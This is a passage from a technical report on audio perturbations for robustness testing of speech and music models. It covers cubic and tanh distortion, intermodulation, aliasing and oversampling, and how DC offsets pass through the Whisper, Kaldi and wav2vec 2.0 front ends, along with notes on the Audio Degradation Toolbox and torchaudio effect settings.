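| $3f_1$ and $3f_2$ | $\tfrac{a}{4}A_1^3$ and $\tfrac{a}{4}A_2^3$ |
| $2f_1+f_2$ and $2f_1-f_2$ | $\tfrac{3a}{4}A_1^2A_2$ each |
| $2f_2+f_1$ and $2f_2-f_1$ | $\tfrac{3a}{4}A_1A_2^2$ each |

Suppose the tones are at 1,000 and 1,200 Hz with an amplitude of 0.5 each, and $a$ is 1/3. The third harmonics, at 3,000 and 3,600 Hz, each have an amplitude of 0.010. The four intermodulation products each have three times that amplitude, 0.031. Two of them, at 3,200 and 3,400 Hz, lie between the harmonics, and the other two, at 800 and 1,400 Hz, lie near the original tones. Together they carry 18 times the power of the third harmonics. THD is measured with a single tone, so it leaves out most of what the curve does to a real recording.

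With three or more tones, every set of three also mixes, producing components at $f_1\pm f_2\pm f_3$. Ten tones produce only ten third harmonics, but 180 products from pairs and 480 from sets of three, though many of these products can share a frequency.

### Voices and mixtures

In a steady vowel, every component is a multiple of the fundamental, so the distortion products, which are sums and differences of those components, are multiples too. UCSD's *Waveshaping*, a section of a textbook by Miller Puckette, gives a more general proof. If a wave repeats after a certain time, its sample values repeat, and a fixed curve turns them into the same outputs, so the distorted wave has the same period. A 115 Hz voice therefore keeps its pitch, and all the new energy lands on 230 Hz, 345 Hz and so on, where the voice already had components.

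Linhard and Bulling use this property to argue that the intermodulation from a small amount of distortion does little harm to speech. This is reasonable for pitch, but intermodulation changes the relative strength of the harmonics, which is mainly how vowels differ.

A simplified vowel in the 115 Hz voice has two strong harmonics near the first formant (460 and 575 Hz, amplitude 0.4 each) and two weaker ones near the second (1,725 and 1,840 Hz, amplitude 0.1 each). The thirteenth harmonic, at 1,495 Hz, lies in the valley between the formants, say 50 dB below the strongest. Since 2 × 460 + 575 = 1,495, the curve with $a=1/3$ adds a component of amplitude 0.016 there. The valley is then only about 27 dB deep. In Whisper's log-mel spectrogram, a band that contains only this harmonic rises by about 0.55, while one that contains only the 460 Hz harmonic falls by 0.03. The peak loses more amplitude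 than the valley gains, but the valley changes much more in the spectrogram because the scale is logarithmic.

When two people talk at once, the distortion adds frequencies that are not harmonics of either voice. For example, fundamentals of 115 and 170 Hz produce components at 60 and 225 Hz. Puckette (2006) gives a musical example in which clipping tones of 300 and 225 Hz together produces only multiples of 75 Hz, so the result sounds like a single low note. Moving one tone slightly causes beating, and other tunings produce rich, inharmonic sounds.

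A loud sound also weakens a quiet one. If a faint bird call at 3,500 Hz sits under a full-scale siren tone at 1,000 Hz, then with $a=1/3$ the siren loses 2.5 dB and the call loses 6 dB. Copies of the call also appear at 1,500 and 5,500 Hz, each at half the amplitude of the weakened call. This makes the test harder for a classifier that has to report both sounds than one would expect from the THD figure.

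The order of processing therefore matters. Distorting a mixture of speech and background noise makes the two intermodulate, as in an overloaded microphone. Distorting the speech before adding the noise avoids this and imitates a bad loudspeaker in a noisy room. Applying a plain delay to the mixture gives the same result as applying it to both sources before mixing.

### Aliasing

The third harmonic of a 3 kHz tone belongs at 9 kHz, above the 8 kHz limit of a recording sampled at 16 kHz, but it doesn't disappear. For sample number $n$,

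$$\cos\frac{2\pi\cdot9000\,n}{16000}=\cos\Bigl(2\pi n-\frac{2\pi\cdot7000\,n}{16000}\Bigr)=\cos\frac{2\pi\cdot7000\,n}{16000}.$$

At a sampling rate of 16 kHz, a 9 kHz wave has the same samples as a 7 kHz wave. The third harmonic of a 3 kHz tone therefore appears at 7 kHz at full strength, as if the spectrum were folded at 8 kHz. This aliasing affects the third harmonic of every tone above 2,667 Hz. A 5 kHz tone has its third harmonic at 15 kHz, which folds down to 1 kHz, in the middle of the range that distinguishes vowels.

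Aliasing also breaks the rule that a distorted voice stays harmonic. The 70th harmonic of a 115 Hz voice would be at 8,050 Hz but folds to 7,950 Hz, which is 15 Hz above the 69th. The periodicity proof relies on the sample values repeating exactly, which happens only if the period is a whole number of samples.

Aliasing probably does little damage to ordinary speech. Voiced sounds have little energy at high frequencies, and an "s", which has a lot, is usually much quieter than a vowel, so the cubic hardly distorts it. Linhard and Bulling skip the filter that would prevent aliasing because they expect the aliases of weak high harmonics to be negligible. This argument doesn't hold for alarms, cymbals or birdsong at full level. Carson, Wright and Bilbao (2025), in *Anti-aliasing of neural distortion effects via model fine tuning*, note that aliases are easiest to hear below the original tone,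 where no harmonic would normally be. They found that aliasing in neural-network copies of one guitar pedal, running at 44.1 kHz and averaged over loud and quiet tones, exceeded a rough threshold of audibility once the pitch passed about 1 kHz.

The usual remedy is oversampling. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aliasing-Free Neural Audio Synthesis*, describe the steps, which for 16 kHz audio are:

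1. Raise the sampling rate by a whole-number factor, and use a low-pass filter to remove everything above 8 kHz that this step creates.
2. Apply the curve at the higher rate, where there is room for the new components.
3. Remove everything above 8 kHz with a second low-pass filter.
4. Return to 16 kHz by discarding the extra samples.

A cubic at most triples the highest frequency in its input, so its products extend no higher than 24 kHz. Oversampling by three gives a rate of 48 kHz, which can hold all of them. DSPRelated's *Nonlinear Elements*, an online copy of Smith's chapter, explains why a factor of two is enough. At 32 kHz, components between 16 and 24 kHz alias to between 8 and 16 kHz, where the second filter removes them.

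This holds only while the signal stays off the flat parts of Smith's curve. The tester should check the peaks after raising the sample rate, because the wave can peak between the original samples.

For curves that create an unlimited series of harmonics, Gu and colleagues say that oversampling by a factor of 4 or 8 is necessary. The choice of resampling filter also affects aliasing. *Resampling Filter Design for Multirate Neural Audio Effect Processing* (2025) tested eightfold oversampling on a neural model of a high-gain guitar amplifier. When used to raise the sample rate, linear interpolation, which draws straight lines between samples, left clearly more aliasing than better filters.

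Another method avoids the higher rate. Gu and colleagues replace each output by the average height of the curve between the previous sample and the current one:

$$y_n=\frac{F(x_n)-F(x_{n-1})}{x_n-x_{n-1}},$$

where $F$ is the antiderivative of the curve. For the cubic, $F(x)=x^2/2-ax^4/4$, and the formula simplifies to

$$y_n=\frac{x_n+x_{n-1}}{2}-\frac a4\,(x_n+x_{n-1})(x_n^2+x_{n-1}^2).$$

The first term is the average of two neighbouring samples, so even when $a$ is zero it causes the same loss of high frequencies as simple interpolation in a chorus. In a robustness test at 16 kHz, this loss would be a second perturbation on top of the distortion, so twofold oversampling is the better choice for a cubic.

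Whether to prevent aliasing depends on what the test should imitate. An overloaded preamplifier distorts the voltage before the converter samples it, and the converter's filter removes frequencies above half the sampling rate, so the recording has harmonics but hardly any aliases. Software that clips a file after recording creates aliases too.

### tanh, hard clipping and overdrive

Many programs use the hyperbolic tangent instead of a cubic. Koffas, Pajola and colleagues (2022), in *Going in Style*, report that the distortion effect in Spotify's *pedalboard* software does. The series for this curve starts with the same two terms as the cubic with $a=1/3$:

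$$\tanh x=x-\frac{x^3}{3}+\frac{2x^5}{15}-\cdots$$

For quiet input the two are therefore practically the same. At higher levels the later terms matter, and tanh keeps rising towards 1, while the cubic has already reached its ceiling of 2/3. Hard clipping changes nothing between −1 and 1 and cuts off everything beyond. The THD for a single tone, without aliasing, is:

| Amplitude reaching the curve | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
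|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic, flat beyond ±1 | 0.08% | 11.1% | 28.8% | 44.2% |
| tanh | 0.08% | 6.7% | 17.3% | 40.6% |
| Hard clipping at ±1 | 0% | 0% | 23.3% | 43.0% |

With enough gain, all three curves turn the tone into a square wave, which has a THD of 48.3%. At lower gains, the amount of distortion differs considerably between curves. At an amplitude of 2, the soft cubic has a higher THD than hard clipping because it starts bending at a lower amplitude.

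The curves also differ in how far up the new harmonics reach. Smith (2010), in *Cubic Soft-Clipper Spectrum*, notes that an odd distortion curve at least triples the bandwidth, and the cubic only triples it until the signal reaches the curve's flat parts. After that, the cubic also creates an endless series of harmonics, but a weaker one than hard clipping does. The hard clipper has a sharp corner, so the strength of its $n$th harmonic eventually falls in proportion to $1/n^2$. The cubic runs smoothly into its flat parts, and its harmonics fall as $1/n^3$. Tanh has no corner anywhere, and its harmonics fall faster still. Hard clipping aliases so badly because its high harmonics are strong. *Antialiased soft clipping using a polynomial approximation of the integrated bandlimited ramp* describes a correction to the four samples around each clipping point that takes little computation and lowers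 the aliases by up to 30 dB.

Because of these differences, a result for hard clipping is weak evidence about a cubic, even at equal THD. Linhard and Bulling matched four other curves by THD, using a 400 Hz tone of amplitude 0.5 and mixing the distorted signal with the clean one. At 10% THD, an algorithm that predicts listeners' ratings scored one sentence from a male speaker at about 4 out of 5 or lower, where 4 means audible but not annoying. None of their curves was a cubic, and three of the four, before mixing, distort quiet and loud tones equally. A cubic set to 10% THD on a loud tone would leave most of the sentence much cleaner.

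SoX's overdrive is a cubic with additions. PyTorch's version, *torchaudio.functional.overdrive*, has a default gain of 20 dB and a "colour" setting that controls the even harmonics. Its source code applies the gain, adds a small bias, applies Smith's curve, and then filters out any constant. The output is three quarters of this signal plus half of the original. At the default gain, any sample beyond about ±0.1 reaches the flat part of the curve. With colour at zero, a tone of amplitude 0.1 has a THD of 10.2% after processing, and a full-scale tone has 24.8%. Without the original signal in the mix, the full-scale tone would have a THD of 44.2%.

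### Timing and loudness

Engineers call a curve of this kind memoryless because each output sample depends only on the input sample at the same position. A consonant burst that starts at sample 8,000 still starts there after distortion. The silent gap before the "t" of "kitchen", which chorus fills with copies of the preceding vowel, stays free of speech. Word times from the clean recording therefore remain a valid reference, and if a model's time stamps shift, the model has made an error. Oversampling filters can delay the whole signal slightly, so the tester has to compensate for that delay.

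The curve does change how loudness varies over time, because it reduces loud passages more than quiet ones. Tones of amplitude 1 and 0.1 differ by 20 dB, but after the cubic with $a=1/3$, their fundamentals differ by 17.5 dB. After SoX's overdrive at its default gain, again with colour at zero, the difference is only 5.4 dB. Stressed and unstressed syllables then have similar levels, as do nearby and distant speakers. The rescaling in some versions of wav2vec 2.0 can't restore these contrasts.

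The overdrive also raises background noise, because it amplifies very quiet sounds by 18 dB and a full-scale tone by only 1 dB. Noise that was 85 dB below the loudest point of the spectrogram ends up 68 dB below it. Whisper's floor, 80 dB below the loudest point, hid this noise in the clean recording. In the distorted one, the noise is 12 dB above the floor and raises the input values in every pause by about 0.3. If a model transcribes the distorted file badly, the cause may therefore be noise between the words as well as harmonics within them. Running the same test on speech with digitally silent pauses would help separate the two.

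## DC offset: where a constant bias survives and where it disappears

With a DC offset of $b$, a recording $x[n]$ becomes

$$y[n]=x[n]+b.$$

A constant offset is itself inaudible, and whether it reaches a model depends on the preprocessing code. One popular front end passes it on, while others remove it completely.

### From 0 Hz to 40 Hz

A constant is a wave of frequency zero, so in an ideal spectrum only the value at 0 Hz changes. But speech models compute spectra from short windowed frames. For the 400-sample frames used at 16 kHz, the periodic Hann window is

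$$w[n]=\tfrac12-\tfrac12\cos\frac{2\pi n}{400}.$$

Multiplying the constant by this window gives $b/2$ minus a cosine of amplitude $b/2$ that completes exactly one cycle per 25-millisecond frame, which is 40 Hz. The bias therefore contributes $200b$ to the discrete Fourier transform at 0 Hz, $-100b$ at 40 Hz (a quarter of the power), and nothing at 80 Hz or above. This spectral leakage stops after one bin because a periodic Hann window has only three non-zero coefficients (at −40, 0 and 40 Hz), as Wikimedia Commons' *DFT-even Hann window & spectral leakage.png* illustrates.

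In the 40 Hz bin, the constant has the same power as a real 40 Hz tone of amplitude $b$, so a model that receives only powers can't distinguish the two in that bin.

The leak ends this sharply only when the transform is as long as the frame. Some software pads the frame with zeros to 512 samples, which puts the bins 31.25 Hz apart. With the same Hann window, the bias then appears at 31, 63 and 94 Hz, at 66%, 14% and 3% of its 0 Hz amplitude.

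### Removing the constant

Subtracting the mean is the cleanest way to remove a constant offset. The mean of $x+b$ is the mean of $x$ plus $b$, so recordings with and without the offset become identical after subtraction. This works on a whole file or frame by frame, but a whole-file mean can't correct an offset that changes during the file. If only the first half has the offset, subtraction leaves an offset of $+b/2$ in the first half and $-b/2$ in the second.

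A DC-blocking filter can follow such changes. Smith (2007), in *DC Blocker*, gives the usual form:

$$y[n]=x[n]-x[n-1]+R\,y[n-1].$$

The difference between neighbouring samples cancels any constant, and the feedback term, whose coefficient $R$ is slightly below 1, restores most of the other frequencies. Smith recommends $R = 0.995$ at 44.1 kHz, which weakens frequencies below about 35 Hz by at least 3 dB. At 16 kHz, the same $R$ lowers that cutoff to about 13 Hz, which is why *DC filter* (2003), a code note based on Smith's filter, warns against fixing $R$ without knowing the sampling rate.

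The filter also needs time to settle. If it starts from zero, the first sample of a biased file is a jump of size $b$, which adds a decaying term $bR^n$ to the output. ETSI's *ES 201 108* (2003), a European standard for phones that compute speech features and send them to a remote recogniser, uses $R=0.999$. At 16 kHz, an offset of 0.1 then stays above 0.05 for 43 milliseconds and takes 0.43 seconds to fall by 60 dB. A short command that starts at the first sample could overlap with this tail.

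Pre-emphasis is an older step that strengthens high frequencies by computing $x[n]-0.97\,x[n-1]$. It turns a constant $b$ into $0.03b$, a reduction of 30 dB. It also weakens a 115 Hz fundamental by 25 dB, so the bias falls by only 5 dB relative to the lowest component of the voice, compared with 22 dB relative to a component at 1,000 Hz.

The lower limit of the mel filters also affects how much of the offset remains. Filters that start at 0 Hz exclude the 0 Hz bin, since a triangle has zero height at its corner, but they include the leak at 40 Hz. Starting at 20 Hz doesn't help, because 40 Hz is still inside. Starting at 40 Hz removes the leak completely for 400-sample frames, because the affected bin sits on the corner. The filters that Ramires and Serra (2019) used to classify instruments start at 40 Hz, and ETSI's start at 64 Hz.

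### What Whisper receives

OpenAI's code for Whisper, which My Interview Practice hosts a copy of, contains none of the removal steps. It uses FFmpeg to mix the file down to one channel, resample it and convert it to 16-bit numbers. It then applies the Hann window without first subtracting the mean or using pre-emphasis.

The mel filters come from the Python library librosa, and the call leaves their lower limit at the default, which is 0 Hz according to librosa's documentation. The call also uses the default mel scale, Slaney's version, which is evenly spaced in hertz up to 1,000 Hz, rather than the logarithmic formula often quoted for Whisper. With 80 bands, the first filter runs from 0 to 74 Hz, peaks at 37 Hz, and contains only the 40 Hz bin. The second filter runs from 37 to 112 Hz and barely includes the same bin, so it receives the bias 11 dB more weakly.

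An offset therefore appears as a bright line across the bottom two of the spectrogram's 80 rows, during both speech and pauses. For $b=0.1$, these rows have values of about 1.10 and 0.82 where nothing else is present. If the strongest harmonic in the recording also has an amplitude of 0.1, the floor is at about −0.89, so in a digitally silent pause the offset raises the bottom row from the floor almost to the maximum.

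Much smaller offsets also show up because the scale is logarithmic. With $b=0.001$, the bottom row in that pause still rises by 1.0, half of the full range. Even an offset of a single 16-bit step, 1/32,768, lies about 9 dB above the floor. Whisper's training audio almost certainly contains many recordings with offsets of this size, so the model has had many chances to learn to ignore a bright bottom row. I therefore expect little damage, though this is an inference rather than a measurement.

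The remaining 78 rows can change only through the floor. The floor sits 80 dB below the loudest point of the spectrogram, and the bias becomes that point roughly when $b$ exceeds the amplitude of the strongest harmonic in the recording.

If that harmonic has an amplitude of 0.05 and $b$ is 0.1, the maximum and the floor both rise by nearly 6 dB. Any sound between 80 and 74 dB below the loudest speech disappears, and every value on the floor goes up by about 0.14. In an ordinary recording, background noise is usually well above that level and nothing else changes. But in a five-second clip padded to 30 seconds with digital silence, most of the input is on the floor and therefore shifts. With $b=0.5$, the floor would be only about 60 dB below the loudest speech, which could start to hide breaths and weak consonants. A bias can therefore affect quiet parts throughout the clip, but only if it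 is louder than the speech.

### Kaldi and wav2vec 2.0

Kaldi is an older open-source toolkit for speech recognition whose features many later models still use. By default, as Vesely, Motlicek and Povey set it in *feature-window.h*, it subtracts the mean of each frame. The companion file by Vesely, Motlicek and colleagues, *feature-window.cc*, fixes the order of operations:

1. Add a little random noise (dither).
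2. Subtract the frame's mean.
3. Compute the frame's energy.
4. Apply pre-emphasis with a coefficient of 0.97.
5. Multiply by the window.

The mean is subtracted before anything else is measured, so a constant offset can't affect the energy or the spectrum. If dither is off or uses the same random numbers, the features of $x$ and $x+b$ agree up to rounding. PyTorch's *torchaudio.compliance.kaldi* also subtracts the mean by default. Unless someone has turned that option off, a DC-offset test on a model that uses these features measures only side effects such as clipping.

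Whether a constant offset survives in wav2vec 2.0's input depends on the model version and the library. Rescaling the waveform to zero mean removes the offset, but libraries don't always apply this step to the same model family. PyTorch distributes the original base model with waveform normalisation switched off. A user report that Lightrun reproduces shows that Hugging Face's tokenizer normalises the input by default for a fine-tuned version of that base model. SpeechBrain, a speech toolkit, looks up the right setting for each model when loading it.

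Even without this rescaling, the base model removes the constant one step later. Its first convolutional layer computes weighted sums of ten neighbouring samples, so a bias $b$ shifts each of the layer's 512 output channels by a fixed amount, $b$ times the sum of that channel's weights. Hugging Face's *Wav2Vec2* documentation lists group normalisation of this first layer as the default. In the standard code, each channel is its own group, so the normalisation subtracts each channel's average over time, which removes the shift.

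Padding breaks this cancellation. If a biased five-second clip is batched with a 20-second one and the gap is filled with zeros, the average over time contains only a quarter of the bias, so subtracting it leaves three quarters in the speech. The model's output can then depend on which other clips are in the batch. Testing one file at a time avoids the problem, as does subtracting the mean before padding.

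Other versions of wav2vec 2.0 use layer normalisation in all seven convolutional layers. Layer normalisation averages across channels at each moment instead of across time, so it can't remove a bias that differs between channels. These versions depend on the zero-mean step to remove the offset, and if a user forgets that step, the offset enters the network.

| Front end | Step that removes the constant | What is left of it |
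|---|---|---|
| Whisper | none | the two lowest mel bands |
| Kaldi, default settings | mean of each frame | nothing |
| ETSI standard | DC-blocking filter | a fading tail at the start |
| wav2vec 2.0, normalised waveform | mean of the whole clip | nothing |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, raw waveform | group normalisation in the first layer | nothing, unless the batch has padding |

### Damage that outlasts the constant

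An offset uses up part of the file's range. With $b=0.1$, a wave that is symmetrical around its centre can reach only 0.9 before its top hits the limit. This reduces headroom by 0.9 dB, which is not much. The loss can be larger in a mix because, as Smith points out, offsets from several tracks can add up. Ten tracks with an offset of 0.02 each give 0.2 in total, while the combined level of ten unrelated sounds is only about three times the level of one.

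If the recording already reaches full scale, the offset pushes the peaks on one side past the limit, and saving the file clips them. For a full-scale sine wave with $b=0.1$, this flattens 14% of every cycle. The fundamental falls to 0.98, and a second harmonic of 0.018 and a third of 0.016 appear, along with many weaker ones. Subtracting the mean afterwards recentres the wave but doesn't restore the clipped peaks. Floating-point files can store values above 1, but Whisper's loading code converts everything to 16 bits, which clips the peaks at that stage instead.

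A constant bias also produces a click where the recording meets digital silence, because the waveform jumps by $b$ and a jump contains all frequencies. Padding a biased clip with zeros creates such a jump at the end of the speech. With $b=0.1$ and the jump in the middle of a Whisper frame, the click at 1,000 Hz is about 32 dB weaker than a harmonic of amplitude 0.1. This is still 48 dB above the floor, so it raises the value there by 1.2 compared with silence. A listener hears the click too, even though the offset itself was inaudible. A tester can avoid the click by padding the clip before adding the constant, though the offset then covers the padding as well.

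A DC offset can make simple speech detectors fail completely. Many systems run these detectors before the recogniser to skip pauses, and they often compare the energy of each frame with a threshold. If speech has a root-mean-square (RMS) level of 0.05 (the square root of the average squared sample) and background noise has a level of 0.001, the speech is 34 dB stronger than the pauses. Since squared levels add, an offset of 0.1 raises the pauses to 0.100 and the speech to 0.112, which reduces the difference to 1 dB. A threshold anywhere between the old levels now marks the whole file as speech. *Fixed-Point DC Blocking Filter with Noise-Shaping* (bristow-johnson, 2000) gives this as a reason for removing offsets, since converters are never totally free of them and silence should equal zero. ETSI's front end and Kaldi both compute frame energy after removing the offset.

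The offset also makes volume normalisation inaccurate. Software that scales the file above to a target RMS measures 0.112 instead of the speech's 0.05, so the speech comes out 7 dB too quiet. The error is smaller with peak normalisation. If the speech peaks at 0.3 and the offset raises the peak to 0.4, the speech comes out 2.5 dB too quiet. A model tested on the normalised file may fail because of the lower volume, and a cubic applied after normalisation would distort the speech less than the tester intended.

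It is also misleading to express the strength of an offset as a signal-to-noise ratio. For speech at 0.05 and an offset of 0.1, the ratio is

$$20\log_{10}\frac{0.05}{0.1}\approx-6\text{ dB}.$$

White noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of −6 dB would have twice the amplitude of the speech and make many words hard to understand. A constant offset at the same nominal ratio goes unnoticed by listeners, and Kaldi removes it. A benchmark that used this ratio to measure severity would rate the two as equal, even though the offset may not reach the model.

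### A bias before the cubic

So far the constant has simply been added to the sound. A nonlinear curve multiplies the two. Put $x+b$ through the cubic $y=x-ax^3$, with $x=A\cos\theta$:

$$(x+b)^3=x^3+3bx^2+3b^2x+b^3.$$

The term $3bx^2$ contains a constant and a wave at twice the input frequency. Collecting terms for $A=1$, $a=1/3$ and $b=0.1$ gives:

| Component | Formula (magnitude) | Without bias | With bias |
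|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | $b-ab^3-\tfrac32abA^2$ | 0 | 0.050 |
| Fundamental | $A-\tfrac34aA^3-3ab^2A$ | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Second harmonic | $\tfrac32abA^2$ | 0 | 0.05 |
| Third harmonic | $\tfrac14aA^3$ | 0.083 | 0.083 |

With the bias, total harmonic distortion rises from 11.1% to 13.1%. (The peaks now reach 1.1, slightly beyond the cubic's turning point, so a version that stays flat there gives slightly different numbers.)

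Quiet sounds change more in relative terms. The second harmonic is $6b/A$ times as strong as the third, so at $A=0.1$ it is six times as strong, and the offset raises total distortion from 0.08% to 0.5%. Two tones also produce components at the sum and difference of their frequencies. Tones at 1,000 and 1,200 Hz with amplitudes of 0.5 each create components of amplitude 0.025 at 200 and 2,200 Hz, stronger than either tone's third harmonic.

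The order of processing therefore matters. If a tester distorts the speech and then adds the offset, subtracting the mean recovers the distorted speech exactly. If the offset comes first, the second harmonic remains after any later correction. Subtracting the original 0.1 would create a new offset of about −0.05, because the curve has already halved the constant. The second case occurs when a microphone circuit adds an offset before an overloaded amplifier distorts the signal.

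Distortion can also create an offset if its curve is asymmetrical. Linhard and Bulling tested half-wave rectification, which sets the negative half of the wave to zero. At the mixing ratio they use for 10% distortion, a tone of amplitude 0.5 acquires an offset of about 0.06 before the final level adjustment. They left the offset in because a DC blocker could add small errors to the room responses their system estimates. In speech, this offset rises and falls with the loudness of the voice, so subtracting the file's overall mean wouldn't remove it.

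A chorus only rescales a constant offset, because delaying a constant doesn't change it and the delayed copies always add to the original. If all copies have their nominal strength, the chorus settings in *Speech Robust Bench* turn an offset of 0.1 into 0.144.

### Evidence from models

No published experiment appears to add a constant offset to a model's input and measure the change in its errors. The effects above follow from the code and the arithmetic, which show what reaches a model but not how many words it gets wrong.

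The closest experiment to a DC offset test concerns inaudible low frequencies in general. *Analysing Scattering-Based Music Content Analysis Systems* (Rodríguez-Algarra, Sturm and Maruri-Aguilar, 2016) examined genre classifiers that had done unusually well on GTZAN, a collection of 30-second excerpts in ten genres. Most of the classifiers used scattering features, which are computed by passing the sound through a bank of filters and measuring the output of each. Deeper versions repeat the process on the results. Several of the filters lie below 20 Hz, the usual lower limit of hearing.

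The researchers trained the classifiers on the original recordings. They then passed the test recordings through a high-pass filter that weakened everything below 20 Hz by at least 30 dB, and checked that they could hear no difference. Accuracy, averaged over genres, fell sharply. They ran the test on a random split of the collection and on a cleaned split, which left out repeated and distorted recordings and kept each artist on one side only:

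| Features | Random split: original → filtered | Cleaned split: original → filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Mel spectrogram | 78.0% → 39.2% | 53.3% → 30.1% |
| Scattering, one layer | 79.2% → 31.6% | 55.0% → 22.4% |
| Scattering, two layers | 88.0% → 50.8% | 66.5% → 44.5% |
| Scattering, three layers | 83.6% → 64.8% | 68.3% → 53.2% |

These drops may exaggerate how much the classifiers relied on the low frequencies. The scattering features are logarithms, so a 30 dB cut moves them far outside the range seen in training, and that alone can cause errors. In a second experiment that avoids this problem, Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues trained a simple decision tree using only the features below 20 Hz. It reached 60.4% on the random split, where guessing would give 10%, and 22.5% on the cleaned split. The inaudible part of the recordings clearly carried information about the labels, but much of it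 probably came from the artist or the recording equipment rather than the genre.

The published accuracies don't isolate the effect of DC, because the high-pass filter removed the constant together with rumble and everything else below 20 Hz. The study's mel spectrogram also used 740-millisecond frames, which are long enough to resolve frequencies little more than 1 Hz apart. Whisper uses 25-millisecond frames, in which the whole range below 20 Hz falls into the lowest two bins.

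Recorders can add a DC offset to the audio they capture. Koenig and Lacey (2014) measured nine small digital recorders and found that the average offset stayed consistent as long as the surroundings and the recorder's configuration did. They recommend using it only to rule a recorder out, since a different room or setting could change the value. This makes the offset poor forensic evidence, but a classifier can still use it if it is consistent within the training data. If all the genuine voices in a collection came from one recorder and all the synthetic ones from software that produces no offset, a detector that doesn't remove the offset could learn to tell them apart by it. Subtracting the mean from every test file and scoring the detector again would reveal this, since the correction is inaudible.

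## Software for generating the effects, and how to set up a fair test

Most testers use an audio library's chorus or distortion function instead of writing their own. Two libraries can use the same name for effects that differ in distortion curve, delay or strength. A result is hard to interpret unless the tester records the exact settings and rules out side effects of the software.

### The Audio Degradation Toolbox

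In 2013, researchers mostly evaluated music-analysis software on clean recordings. *The Audio Degradation Toolbox and Its Application to Robustness Evaluation* (Mauch and Ewert, 2013) provided Matlab code for degrading recordings in a controlled way. Its 14 basic units do not include chorus, flanger or DC offset. They are added noise, added sounds, attenuation, aliasing, clipping, delay, dynamic range compression, impulse responses (measurements of how a room or device alters sound), high-pass and low-pass filters, MP3 compression, saturation, speed-up and "wow" resampling.

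Saturation is the toolbox's harmonic distortion, and the project page, SoundSoftware's *Audio Degradation Toolbox*, lists it under that name. The code by Mauch (2013), in *degradationUnit_applyHarmonicDistortion.m*, replaces each sample $x$ with

$$\sin\Bigl(\frac{\pi x}{2}\Bigr),$$

repeats this three times by default, and normalises the result. A comment in the file calls the distortion quadratic, which is wrong, because the sine curve is symmetrical and adds only odd harmonics. One pass gives a full-scale tone a THD of 12%, and three passes give 31%.

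The wow unit imitates a record player or tape machine whose speed wavers. Ewert (2013), in *degradationUnit_applyWowResampling.m*, moves an event at time $t$ to

$$F(t)=t+\frac{a\sin(2\pi rt)}{2\pi r},$$

where $a$ is the largest change in speed and $r$ the number of cycles per second. The defaults are 1.5% and 0.5 Hz, so the pitch swings by about 26 cents and events move by up to 4.8 milliseconds. This makes it a vibrato rather than a flanger. The code warps only complete cycles, so at the default rate a clip shorter than two seconds comes out unchanged. A tester with a collection of one-word commands could report perfect robustness to an effect that never happened.

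When a unit shifts events in time, the toolbox also converts the time stamps of the correct answers. Otherwise a beat tracker that found every beat in a recording sped up by 2% would appear increasingly inaccurate as the song went on, because a beat originally at 60 seconds now falls at 58.8. The wow code wrongly moves the time stamps even where it leaves the audio unchanged, but the error is under 5 milliseconds, which hardly matters when the scoring allows 50 or 70, as in Mauch and Ewert's experiments.

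The user sets the clipping unit's severity by choosing what share of the samples to clip, and the code finds the gain that produces it. Quiet and loud recordings then have the same share of clipped samples, which a fixed gain can't guarantee.

### What a chain can and cannot show

Units can be joined into chains that imitate real situations. Mauch and Ewert's "vinyl" chain applies the impulse response of a record player, adds crackle, makes the speed waver at the rate of a turning LP and adds light pink noise (noise that is stronger at low frequencies). They sent 100 rock and pop songs through this and five other treatments, then submitted all the versions to a song-identification service run by the company EchoNest:

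| Version | Correct | Wrong song | Not identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Strong MP3 compression | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Smartphone recording | 5 | 7 | 88 |
| Vinyl | 4 | 0 | 96 |
| Radio broadcast | 3 | 3 | 94 |
| Smartphone playback | 0 | 1 | 99 |
| Live recording | 0 | 0 | 100 |

People could still easily recognise all the songs. Mauch and Ewert don't find the failures surprising, because the service has to distinguish different versions of the same song and so relies on details of a particular recording.

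The vinyl result doesn't show which of the four units caused the failures. Pink noise is an unlikely cause, since in a separate test the service still identified 80 songs when the noise was only 10 dB weaker than the music. The impulse response, the crackle or the wavering speed could each be enough, or the service might fail only when two are combined. Testing every combination of the four units takes 16 runs, including the clean one. Testing each unit alone takes four runs and is the sensible place to start.

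Mauch and Ewert compared two chord-labelling programs, HPA and Chordino, on 180 Beatles songs. On the original recordings, HPA had a median score of 0.84 and Chordino 0.80. After their smartphone-playback chain, which combines a phone speaker's impulse response with light noise, HPA fell to 0.36 and Chordino only to 0.67. The speaker weakens everything below about 500 Hz, so they suspected that the missing bass was the cause and tested a high-pass filter by itself. HPA's median dropped to 0.60 with the filter at 200 Hz, 0.29 at 400 Hz and 0.05 at 800 Hz, while Chordino's never fell below 0.73. The filter alone was enough to reverse the ranking, which is much more useful to know when trying to repair HPA than the result for the whole chain.

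### What current tools produce

SoX offers all four effects. PyTorch's torchaudio library has its own flanger, overdrive and DC shift but no chorus, according to the function list in Debian's *functional.rst*. Python users could get SoX's chorus through a separate torchaudio module, but PyTorch deprecated that module in version 2.8, according to PyTorch's *torchaudio.sox_effects*, and version 2.9 removed everything deprecated in 2.8, according to PyTorch's *torchaudio* page. An older test script that uses this module may therefore stop working after an update. Using the same settings on the command line may not reproduce the old files exactly, because the SoX command adds some processing steps automatically and PyTorch's interface did not.

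| Effect | SoX | torchaudio 2.8 | Audio Degradation Toolbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chorus | sine or triangle; no default settings | only through SoX | none |
| Flanger | delay sweeps from 0 to 2 ms, sine at 0.5 Hz, copy at 71% | same defaults | none |
| Distortion | "overdrive", gain 20 dB, colour 20 | same defaults, cubic curve | "saturation", sine curve applied three times |
| DC offset | any shift up to ±2 | same range, clips at ±1 | none |

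Spotify's Pedalboard has a chorus and a tanh distortion, and audiomentations, a Python library for augmentation, also has a tanh distortion.

Naming SoX's chorus effect without its settings doesn't define a test, because the user has to supply every number. The examples in SoX's manual range from one copy delayed by 55 milliseconds to three copies delayed by 40, 50 and 60 milliseconds. Based on its code, FFmpeg would turn similar numbers into something closer to a flanger.

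"Distortion" is no better defined. The THD for a single tone, without aliasing, depends on both the program and the level:

| Distortion | Tone of amplitude 0.1 | Full-scale tone |
|---|---|---|
| Toolbox saturation, default | 1.0% | 31% |
| torchaudio overdrive, 20 dB gain, colour 0 | 10.2% | 24.8% |
| tanh with no gain | 0.08% | 6.7% |

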